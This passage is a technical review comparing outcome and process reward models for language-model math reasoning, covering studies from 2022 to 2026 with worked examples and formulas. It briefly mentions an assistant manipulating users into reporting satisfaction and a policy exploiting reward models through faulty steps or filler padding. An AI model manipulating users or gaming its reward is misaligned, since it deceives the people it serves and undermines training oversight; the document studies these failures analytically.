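Without a reward model, training on final answers produced almost the same number of right answers as training on steps, but far more faulty reasoning. In one example, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly finds 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2. The answer, 12, is right, so final-answer training reinforces the whole text.

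Two raters checked the solutions, and they often disagreed. If a solution counts as flawed only when both objected, the trace error rates in the first two rows are 4.8% and 7.9%. If one objection is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. The model trained on final answers has the higher rate under either rule.

The most surprising row is the policy trained on ORM scores, which had a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the policy trained on final answers. Both systems used the same final-answer labels, with no human judgments of steps and no written solutions beyond the five in the prompt. In the final-answer system, a program applied the labels directly, while in the ORM system, a model trained on the labels scored the solutions. The ORM system also filtered more strictly, keeping only the best of 96 solutions, while the other kept every solution with the right answer. This result is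 more fragile than the first. Counting only the errors that both raters saw, trace error was 2.1% for training on final answers and 2.6% for training on ORM scores, so the whole improvement depends on solutions the raters disagreed about.

Human step labels added little once an ORM was available. Choosing solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points and trace error by 0.9. The type of supervision made no visible difference on pre-algebra problems from MATH, where every system got 60% to 70% wrong.

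How the model was trained did matter when the system could decline to answer. Declining the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores cut the error rate on the rest about fivefold for a model trained on written solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but only threefold for the model trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge its confidence better when sound steps and correct answers occur together.

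### How an ORM comes to agree with step labels

The researchers also compared the ORM's predictions with both kinds of label on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. Averaged over all steps, the predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time, even though the ORM had been trained on outcome labels.

This is partly because an ORM estimates the chance of finishing correctly. The faulty egg solution begins with a correct step, which has a step label of 1 and an outcome label of 0. The chance of still finishing correctly at that point is 0.8, so even a perfect ORM's score would be closer to the step label than to the outcome label it was trained on. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone, where the final answer is already determined, so something else must also contribute.

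They explain this by arguing that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing. The trace errors support this. Choosing solutions with the ORM instead of by majority vote cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so a scorer that used only the answer would have had no basis for favoring the sound solutions among them.

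They warned against generalizing the finding, which may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without written steps and how rarely wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In other tasks, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. An ORM trained on such outcomes would not learn to penalize the manipulation.

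A similar effect has since appeared in generative verifiers, again in mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4B model writes a check, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the outcome, and earns a reward only if the outcome verdict is right. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step, which was higher than every trained PRM in the comparison but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini. The proposed reason resembles the one from 2022. If checking the steps helps the model judge the outcome, rewarding correct outcome verdicts also rewards careful checking.

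### More step labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They fine-tuned all their large models from GPT-4 and released the labels as PRM800K. They used one fixed generator for every solution and compared only how well each reward model picked out a solution with the right answer.

Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. This kept the comparison with final-answer labels simple, because the step labels added only the position of the first error.

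The PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. The ORM's score is its prediction at the last token. On 500 MATH problems held out from training, choosing the solution the PRM scored highest out of 1,860 gave the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples rose, much as Cobbe and colleagues had seen in 2021, but the PRM's accuracy did not fall.

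The PRM also led on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

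The ORM's small overall lead over majority voting comes entirely from the AMC, a competition on which the generator's most common answer was usually wrong. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, which test first-year university material. The PRM's lead over the ORM is about 21 questions.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to easier credit assignment. On a hard problem, nearly every solution contains an error, so an outcome label of 0 adds little information. If 95% of solutions are wrong, learning that another is wrong provides about 0.07 bits, compared with 1 bit when half are wrong. Step labels also identify where the error is, which remains informative however often the generator fails.

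The researchers also saw a benefit for AI safety. Developers often expect a safer training method to reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Step supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, and here it also improved performance, so the alignment tax was negative. The researchers said they did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

The PRM still makes mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently colored balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted the generator's solution, which counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per color. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the color Alice moved and he can return either of them.

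### What false positives do to an ORM

The two reward models in the large experiment learned from very different solutions, so the experiment does not show that step labels caused the improvement. To get the most from expensive human labels, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. An ORM trained on this set would learn mostly from wrong solutions, so the researchers trained it on 100 ordinary samples per problem instead. Its training set was ten times larger but contained none of the specially selected wrong solutions. Training an ORM on a mixture of ordinary samples and PRM800K solutions did not help.

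A final-answer check also gives the label 1 to false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This trains the ORM to accept their mistakes. If a faulty argument reaches the right answer 30% of the time, the ORM learns, with enough data, to score it 0.3, while a label for sound reasoning would always be 0. False positives are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the right answers from one 7B mathematics model, with Claude as the judge.

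To separate these influences, the researchers used the large PRM as a substitute for human labelers. They trained small reward models, whose base models had used about 200 times less computation than GPT-4, on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step up to the first error, from the large PRM
- one label per solution, which is 1 only if the large PRM accepts every step
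- one label per solution from an ordinary check of the final answer

The first two kinds of label differ only in whether they show where the error is, and the last two differ mainly in how they treat false positives. The researchers varied the amount of data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and measured best-of-500 accuracy. Models trained on step labels were the most accurate at every size. Among the models trained on one label per solution, those with labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. An ordinary ORM therefore does worse both because its labels don't show where the error is and because they include false positives.

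The effect of false positives is surprising because the test graded only final answers, so a scorer was not penalized for picking a solution that reached the right answer by luck. The harm probably comes from generalization, since a faulty step that led to the right answer on one training problem will usually fail on a new one.

Lightman and colleagues left open which outcome labels make the fairer comparison, but they preferred those from the large PRM because they thought MATH has more false positives than many other domains. Those labels come from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of human step judgments, so using them does not avoid the expense of human step labeling.

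The small experiment may also explain why the 2022 comparison found so little difference. In it, a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step labels did better only when both were plentiful. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while their ORM could learn from 96 samples for each of about 7,000 problems. Favoring convincing wrong solutions when choosing which to label also made step labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

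### Fourteen subjects

In 2025 Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics. They compared conventional (discriminative) and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM, using the same base models and data. Their generative PRM follows Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025), who trained a model to write out a check of each step. With 8,000 step labels, that model outperformed conventional PRMs trained on about 100 times as much data, though this result was also in mathematics.

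In the mathematical part of the study, the conventional PRM beat the conventional ORM, as in 2023. Both were trained on PRM800K, and a solution's outcome label was 1 only if human labelers had accepted all its steps, so the ORM's training data contained no false positives. But most of the solutions were wrong, and Lightman and colleagues had considered the set unsuitable for training an ORM. This may partly explain why the ORM did worse. Both generative versions beat the conventional ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

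For the wider comparison, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 subjects with ten answer options each. They trained on about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions and tested on 2,063 others. The table gives the percentage of right answers when each scorer chose among 16 solutions.

| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Conventional ORM | Conventional PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
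|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | **65.3** | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | **70.1** | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | **70.0** | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | **64.6** | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | **76.0** | 73.8 |

The conventional ORM and PRM scored within a point of each other for each of the five generators. The generative ORM scored highest for every generator, beating the generative PRM by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive", which is fair compared with the generative ORM, but the generative PRM beat both conventional models on solutions from two of the generators.

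One likely reason for the change from mathematics is the quality of the step labels. Nobody had paid experts to label steps in law or medicine, so the labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Its prompt included the right answer and an instruction to reject any step that contradicted that answer or was hard to verify. A step could be marked wrong because of the answer it led to, so these labels are partly outcome labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the conventional PRM's accuracy dropped sharply. When a newer model relabelled the MMLU-Pro steps, the conventional PRM improved from 65.6% to 66.6% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions in one set of runs, a little above the ORM's 65.4%. The result may therefore reflect the quality of these labels more than a weakness of step labels in general.

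The generative PRM seems to have a different weakness. To build its training data, the researchers kept only written checks whose verdicts matched the step labels. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removed many of them. It kept 28.0% of the checks, compared with 51.1% for the generative ORM, whose checks had to match just one label. The generative PRM helped least in the subjects where filtering changed the mix of solution lengths most. But a looser filter that undid about a third of this change raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so this explanation is incomplete.

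Lee and colleagues also argue that step scoring gets worse as solutions grow longer. If a PRM judges each step correctly 98% of the time, independently, it accepts every step of a sound 5-step solution in 90% of cases, but of a sound 30-step solution in only 55%. In their theorem, the score of a solution is the product of the step scores, so its logarithm is a sum with one error per step. Let $\Delta$ be the total error in the logarithm and $T$ the number of steps. Then

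$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the minimum average variance of the error per step, $k$ is the greatest distance at which the errors of two steps can be related, and $\rho$ limits how strongly they cancel. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to length.

Under the matching theorem for ORMs, their error stays within a limit that does not depend on length. But the theorem assumes that the variance of the ORM's error has such a limit, so it does not prove that ORMs handle long solutions well. The measurements are mixed. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the conventional PRM, compared with +0.40 for the generative ORM and +0.32 for the conventional ORM.

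The argument about length also concerns recovery from mistakes. A PRM trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong will reject a solution even if the error is later corrected. On ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and PRMs scored especially badly on these. However, this test favors ORMs because it counts acceptance as the correct verdict for all such solutions, including those that never fixed the mistake and reached the right answer by luck, which a PRM should reject. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, identified the same bias in best-of-N tests, which reward a scorer for right answers even when the reasoning is flawed.

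Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, designed a PRM that allows for recovery. For each step $t$ it predicts a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the solution is valid after step $t$ is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

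Suppose the egg solution is certainly valid after step 1, and the misreading in step 2 makes it invalid with probability 0.9, so $p_2 = 0.1$. If step 3 corrects the misreading, with $\alpha_3 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.8$, then $p_3 = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$, whereas a product of step scores would stay at or below 0.1.

This design can also learn from both kinds of label. Step labels train the intermediate probabilities, and an outcome label trains the last one, which depends on all the earlier predictions. Gan and colleagues trained their PRM on a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. A language-model judge filtered the outcome labels to reduce false positives. The new PRM beat an established PRM by an average of 5.6% in guided search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning, although it started from a newer base model.

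No direct replication of the 14-subject study seems to have appeared by late 2026. The nearest test is *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which covers translating sentences into formal logic. It measures how often a scorer ranks a correct translation above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On familiar material, the conventional ORM and PRM were again nearly equal, at 0.762 and 0.756, while the project's generative verifier reached 0.961. On six unfamiliar datasets, the ORM fell to between 0.51 and 0.58, while the PRM did better on five and reached about 0.8 on one. These results support the case for generative scorers, but also suggest that step labels can help a conventional scorer with new material.

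### From choosing solutions to training a model

Most of this evidence comes from best-of-N selection with a fixed generator, which tests whether a scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones among the solutions the generator tends to produce. These results show much less about how well the scorer would work as the reward in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not study.

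One reason is that selection can only go so far. Best-of-N can return a solution $y$ only if $y$ is among the $N$ samples, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns } y) \le N\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

If the generator writes a certain misleading solution once in ten million attempts, even best-of-1,860 sampling returns it less than once in 5,000 tries. Reinforcement learning, however, can make such a rare mistake common if the scorer overrates it, because each update makes high-scoring text more likely. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that in training it is worse for a PRM to accept a wrong step, which can steer the policy towards faulty reasoning, than to reject a correct one, which only slows the search.

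Best-of-N can also understate the value of a PRM, because it reduces the step scores to a single number and discards information about where a solution went wrong. In training, the same scores could give different steps different amounts of credit.

The comparison also leaves out the answer checker. A developer who trains on problems with known answers can use a checker to reward correct answers directly, without an ORM. A PRM's advantage over an ORM in choosing solutions to new problems does not show that it would be a better training reward than a checker.

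In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared final answers, the PRM and the ORM as sources of reward. The model trained on written solutions had a final-answer error of 41.1% when it generated a single answer without random sampling. Further training reduced this to 35.0% with final answers, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. These results are weak evidence about longer training, because the PRM had very few labels and a few rounds of expert iteration gave the model little chance to exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

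Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, made a more direct comparison using GRPO, a method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps whose results matched a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty for excessive length. It was a single number for the whole solution, so the experiment varied what the reward measured but not when it arrived. Accuracy was 63.7% with the step reward and 53.8% with the final-answer reward. Unlike the final-answer reward, the step reward can distinguish between attempts when all of them end in the wrong answer.

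The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces were valid with the step reward and 40% with the final-answer reward, although the paper's abstract reports better traces for the step reward. Solutions from the step-reward model also differed more from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. A mixture of the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on steps, reached 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid traces. Matching the numbers in a reference solution evidently does not ensure sound reasoning, because a policy trained only on the matches can add contradictory or repeated steps around them.

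## 2023–2026: Step scores derived from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so in late 2023 researchers began to calculate step scores from final answers instead. Most methods use the value of a partial solution, which is its chance of ending in the right answer under a given policy.

### Sampling continuations from a step

The most direct way to estimate this chance is to try it. Let $s_t$ be a solution cut off after step $t$. A language model, called the completer, writes $K$ continuations of $s_t$, and an answer checker marks each completed solution $y^{(k)}$. The estimate is the share that end correctly:

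$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\big(x, y^{(k)}\big).$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it is based on random samples. If the true value is $V$, its standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. With $K = 9$ and a true rate of one half, the standard error is 1/6, or about 0.17. A quarter of such estimates will be 3 out of 9 or lower, and another quarter will be 6 out of 9 or higher. Halving the error takes 36 continuations.

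The change in value across a single step is even harder to measure. The first step of the egg problem raises the value from 0.7 to 0.8, but the difference between two estimates with $K = 9$ has a standard error of 0.20, twice the size of the change. The estimates also take considerable computation. A ten-step solution has nine places to stop before the answer, so it needs 81 continuations, or about as much text as 40 complete solutions.

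In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a large training set this way. They sampled about 440,000 distinct solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems and had a 7B mathematics model write eight continuations from each step. They considered a soft label, which is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit a standard language-model training program.

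A hard label can mark a mistaken step as good or a correct step as bad. After the misreading in the egg problem, each continuation still has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, so the probability that at least one of eight does so, and the step is labeled good, is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. A correct step in a problem that the completer solves only 5% of the time will be labeled bad in 66% of cases. Using more continuations makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. With 32 continuations, the misreading is labeled good 97% of the time.

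This probably explains a result from Wang and colleagues, who compared hard labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70B completer, agreement was 86% at four continuations and declined as they added more. The labels were also much worse when the completer had not been trained on the problems, so the good labels depend on that training.

The resulting PRM was useful both for choosing solutions and for training. Using it to choose among 256 solutions that a 70B model generated for each of 500 MATH problems gave 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. The table shows the results of training Mistral-7B with reward models, tested on one answer per problem without random sampling.

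| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Further fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, ORM score at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, PRM score after each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Both reward models learned from the same reference answers, but the step labels took far more computation to produce, and the experiment didn't include an ORM trained on extra solutions generated with the same amount of computation. The reward models also quickly became less useful as the policy improved. After reinforcement learning, choosing the policy's MATH solutions with the PRM, which had learned from weaker models' solutions, gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for majority voting.

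### Why a chance of success is not correctness

Suppose the model misreads the egg problem and writes 60 − 36 = 24, then corrects this to 60 − 12 = 48 because only twelve eggs broke in total, and ends with the right answer, 8. A human labeller would still mark the first step as wrong, but its Monte Carlo score depends on how often the completer corrects it. The policy in the example does so 10% of the time. A completer trained to reread the question might do so 70% of the time, and the same wrong step would then score 0.7.

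One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows the same gap. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution their PRM chose gives the sum of the first six as $108 + 30d$, where $d$ is the common difference. The coefficient of $d$ should be 15, yet the PRM scored this step 0.85. The mistake need not affect the answer, because equal sums mean the seventh term, $18 + 6d$, is zero whatever the first six add up to. The solution correctly finds $d = -3$.

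A correct step can also be useless. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 − 3 = 1 is valid, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues compared labels for whether a step was correct with labels for whether it was both correct and helpful. The two sets of labels matched 98.6% of the time on GSM8K but only 56.9% on the Game of 24.

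Whether this matters depends on the use. On MATH, Wang and colleagues' PRM chose right answers more often than one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data, from models more like the one under test. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the PRM trained on human labels does better. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists scores for two PRMs built on the same 7B model, 28.9 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K. The gap was small on grade-school problems (62.5 against 68.2) but very large on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (7.7 against 44.3). A completer fails after a correct step most often on hard problems.

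Better filtering of Monte Carlo labels helps. A newer method, SCAN, removes some of the noise from these labels, and a 4B model trained with it scored 61.7. However, the same model scored 63.8 without this training when prompted to check each step in writing.

### Finding the first error with fewer samples

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used binary search to find the first mistake in a solution without labelling every step. Its method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples $k$ continuations from its midpoint. If any reaches the correct answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

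For a solution of $M$ steps, the number of continuations grows as $k \log M$ instead of $kM$. With 16 steps and eight continuations at each stopping point, this means 32 instead of 128. But the search relies on each test being right. A midpoint just after the egg misreading would pass 57% of the time, and whenever it did, the search would look for the error only in later steps.

The method also keeps all the continuations in a tree, so that a wrong one can become the starting point of another search. To decide where to search next, it gives each stored continuation of length $\ell$ from a partial solution $s$ the priority

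$$\alpha^{\,1-\hat V(s)}\,\beta^{\,\ell/L},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$ tokens, plus a bonus for partial solutions it has rarely visited. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens has a priority of 0.84 if 90% of the attempts from the same point succeed, but only 0.48 if 10% do. The search therefore favours mistakes that the model could easily have avoided. Lightman and colleagues had a similar reason for showing their labelers convincing wrong solutions.

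With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from sampling at every step. This 75-fold gain overstates the increase in information, because many of the labels belong to solutions with the same opening steps. The team trained on a random tenth of the labels.

The OmegaPRM paper's main result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of the improvement came from sampling 64 solutions and voting, which reached 67.2% without a reward model. Weighting the votes with OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data added nothing. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, voting alone reached 54.7%, and weighting the votes with OmegaPRM's scores raised this to 58.2%.

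Luo and colleagues also found that soft labels work better than hard ones. On a small test of step correctness, a PRM trained on soft labels was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Wang and colleagues had seen no substantial difference between the two. Soft labels at least distinguish between a step from which one attempt in eight succeeds and one from which all eight do.

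### Reading values from an outcome-trained model

A token-level ORM already learns to estimate these values from complete solutions, without extra continuations. Yu and colleagues used such a model, which they called an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), to guide generation. The generator writes $K$ versions of the next step, the OVM scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the $b$ with the highest scores. The generator then writes $K/b$ versions of the next step for each of these, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

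Unlike best-of-N selection, guided search drops poor partial solutions early. On GSM8K, fewer than 35% of the generator's ordinary samples were correct, compared with more than 65% of the solutions remaining at the end of a guided search. The table compares the two uses of outcome training with the same number of samples.

| Task and generator | Samples | ORM ranks complete solutions | OVM guides each step |
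|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 20 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7B | 100 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 100 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 20 | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Game of 24, Llama2-7B | 100 | 95.3% | 98.3% |

The advantage of guided search shrinks as the number of samples grows, because a larger batch of complete solutions is more likely to contain a correct one. The comparison slightly favours guided search, since Yu and colleagues report only the best setting of $b$ for each number of samples.

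They also guided the search with PRMs. A PRM trained only on whether steps were correct failed on the Game of 24, where correct steps often don't lead to a solution. A PRM trained to reward steps that were both correct and helpful learned faster than the OVM, but the OVM eventually performed about as well. On GSM8K, the OVM and the ordinary PRM performed almost equally well. Guiding a search requires information about where a partial solution can lead, and final-answer labels provide this directly.

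The same property causes trouble when a developer uses an ORM to find errors. *GLoRe* (Havrilla and colleagues, 2024) considers a generator that almost always fails at division. An ORM trained on its solutions will give a low score to any problem that needs division, even before the generator has written any steps. If the developer treats the first step with a score of 0.5 or less as the error, they will pick the opening step even when it is sound. The ORM's score is right for this generator, but it underestimates the chance that a better solver could complete the partial solution correctly.

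Havrilla and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the value under an ideal solver, which is 1 as long as the solution contains no fatal mistake. They approximated this with hard labels from eight continuations per step and trained what they called a stepwise ORM. To make the labels more reliable, they marked all earlier steps as good if a step had a successful continuation, and rejected continuations that never used the intermediate results they were supposed to confirm. They also balanced the good and bad labels at each position, since otherwise the model could score well by labeling early steps good and late ones bad.

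For a 13B model on GSM8K, the stepwise ORM judged steps with 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for the ordinary ORM. The test labels came from the same sampling procedure as the stepwise ORM's training labels, so the test favoured the stepwise ORM. The gain was only one or two points on SVAMP, where the problems are easier and the generator solved more of them. This fits the explanation, because a generator that solves more of the problems is closer to the ideal solver.

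The ordinary ORM remained better at judging final answers, with 85% accuracy compared with 80% for the stepwise ORM. Knowing that the generator usually fails at division helps predict whether its answer is right. When a 13B model tried to repair wrong GSM8K solutions by restarting from the error an ORM had located, it fixed 26.2% of them with the ordinary ORM and 28.3% with the stepwise ORM. It fixed almost as many, 28.1%, by rewriting the whole solution without being told where the error was.

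### Token scores from probability ratios

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtained a score for every token without sampling continuations or labelling steps. They used two copies of a language model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, and the other, $\pi_\phi$, learns. The score of a complete solution is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

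$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training uses the ordinary ORM loss on outcome labels. It makes solutions with right answers more probable under $\pi_\phi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and solutions with wrong answers less probable. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the score is a sum with one term per token:

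$$r_\phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each term $r_t$ is an implicit process reward. To see what it measures, let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ terms. The definition of the score gives $\pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding this up over every possible way to continue the first $t$ tokens and dividing by their probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ yields

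$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[ e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta} \right].$$

The running total $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the fixed model might continue. The score of one token, $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$, is the change in that average when the model writes the token, much as an advantage is a change in value.

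In the egg problem, suppose the fixed model solves it 70% of the time, and training multiplies the probability of every right solution by 1.3 and of every wrong one by 0.3. Then $\pi_\phi$ solves it 91% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the faulty solution gets these scores:

| After step | Value under the fixed model | Probability ratio so far | Implicit reward of the step | Advantage of the step |
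|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.8 | 1.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 (misreading) | 0.1 | 0.40 | −1.01 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.32 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| 4 (wrong answer) | 0 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Under both scores, most of the blame falls on the misreading. The formula for $q_t$ is exact for any pair of models, but it uses an expectation of the learned score, not of the true outcome. If $\pi_\phi$ judges unfamiliar continuations badly, its token scores will be wrong too, even if it perfectly classifies the complete solutions in its training data.

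*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) used these scores in a training method called PRIME. PRIME combines them with the reward from an answer checker and updates $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest rollouts throughout training. Because the updates need only outcome labels, the scorer can adapt as the policy changes, unlike Math-Shepherd's fixed PRM. Compared with training on final-answer rewards alone, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps and finished with a reward 6.9% higher. The reported average gain of 15.1% over the starting model on reasoning benchmarks includes the effect of the final-answer reward.

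Later tests suggest these scores locate errors poorly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained a 4B model with the method of Yuan, Li and colleagues. The trained model scored 26.7 on ProcessBench with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000, well below the 63.8 that the same model scored when only prompted. The version with more data averaged 68.8% over five benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions, one point above majority voting. Token scores may still help reinforcement learning if they are right on average, since scoring errors can cancel over many rollouts, whereas finding the first error in a solution requires judging that particular solution correctly.

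### Rewarding the value or the change in value

Math-Shepherd rewards a step with the estimated chance of success after it, which is the Q-function. An advantage subtracts the chance of success before the step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this subtraction can decide whether training aims at the right goal. Let $\mu$ be any fixed policy that supplies the step scores, which need not be the one in training. For text with a single reward at the end, the advantages along a solution add up to

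$$\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = R(x,y) - V^{\mu}(x),$$

because the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the egg problem. The subtracted term depends on the problem but not on the solution. A policy that maximizes the expected total of these step rewards therefore also maximizes the expected final reward, even if $\mu$ itself is a poor solver.

Q-values do not cancel in this way. Suppose $\mu$ succeeds 90% of the time from some point in a solution, and the policy then adds ten filler sentences that leave this chance unchanged. The filler earns 9 points in total if the rewards are Q-values and none if they are advantages, while a right answer earns 1 point.

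Jia and colleagues give a counterexample that does not depend on padding. In essence, a policy chooses between two methods, A and B, and then works carefully or carelessly. The policy $\mu$ chooses A and always works carelessly, so it always fails.

| Method and work | True expected reward | Total of Q-values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | **1** | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = **1** |
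| A, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = **7/6** | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| B, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Method A has a Q-value of 0 and B has a Q-value of 1/2 because $\mu$ works carelessly, which always fails with A but sometimes succeeds with B. A policy trained to maximize the total Q-value will choose B and work carefully, earning a true reward of 2/3 instead of the 1 it could earn with A. The total advantages match the true rewards exactly.

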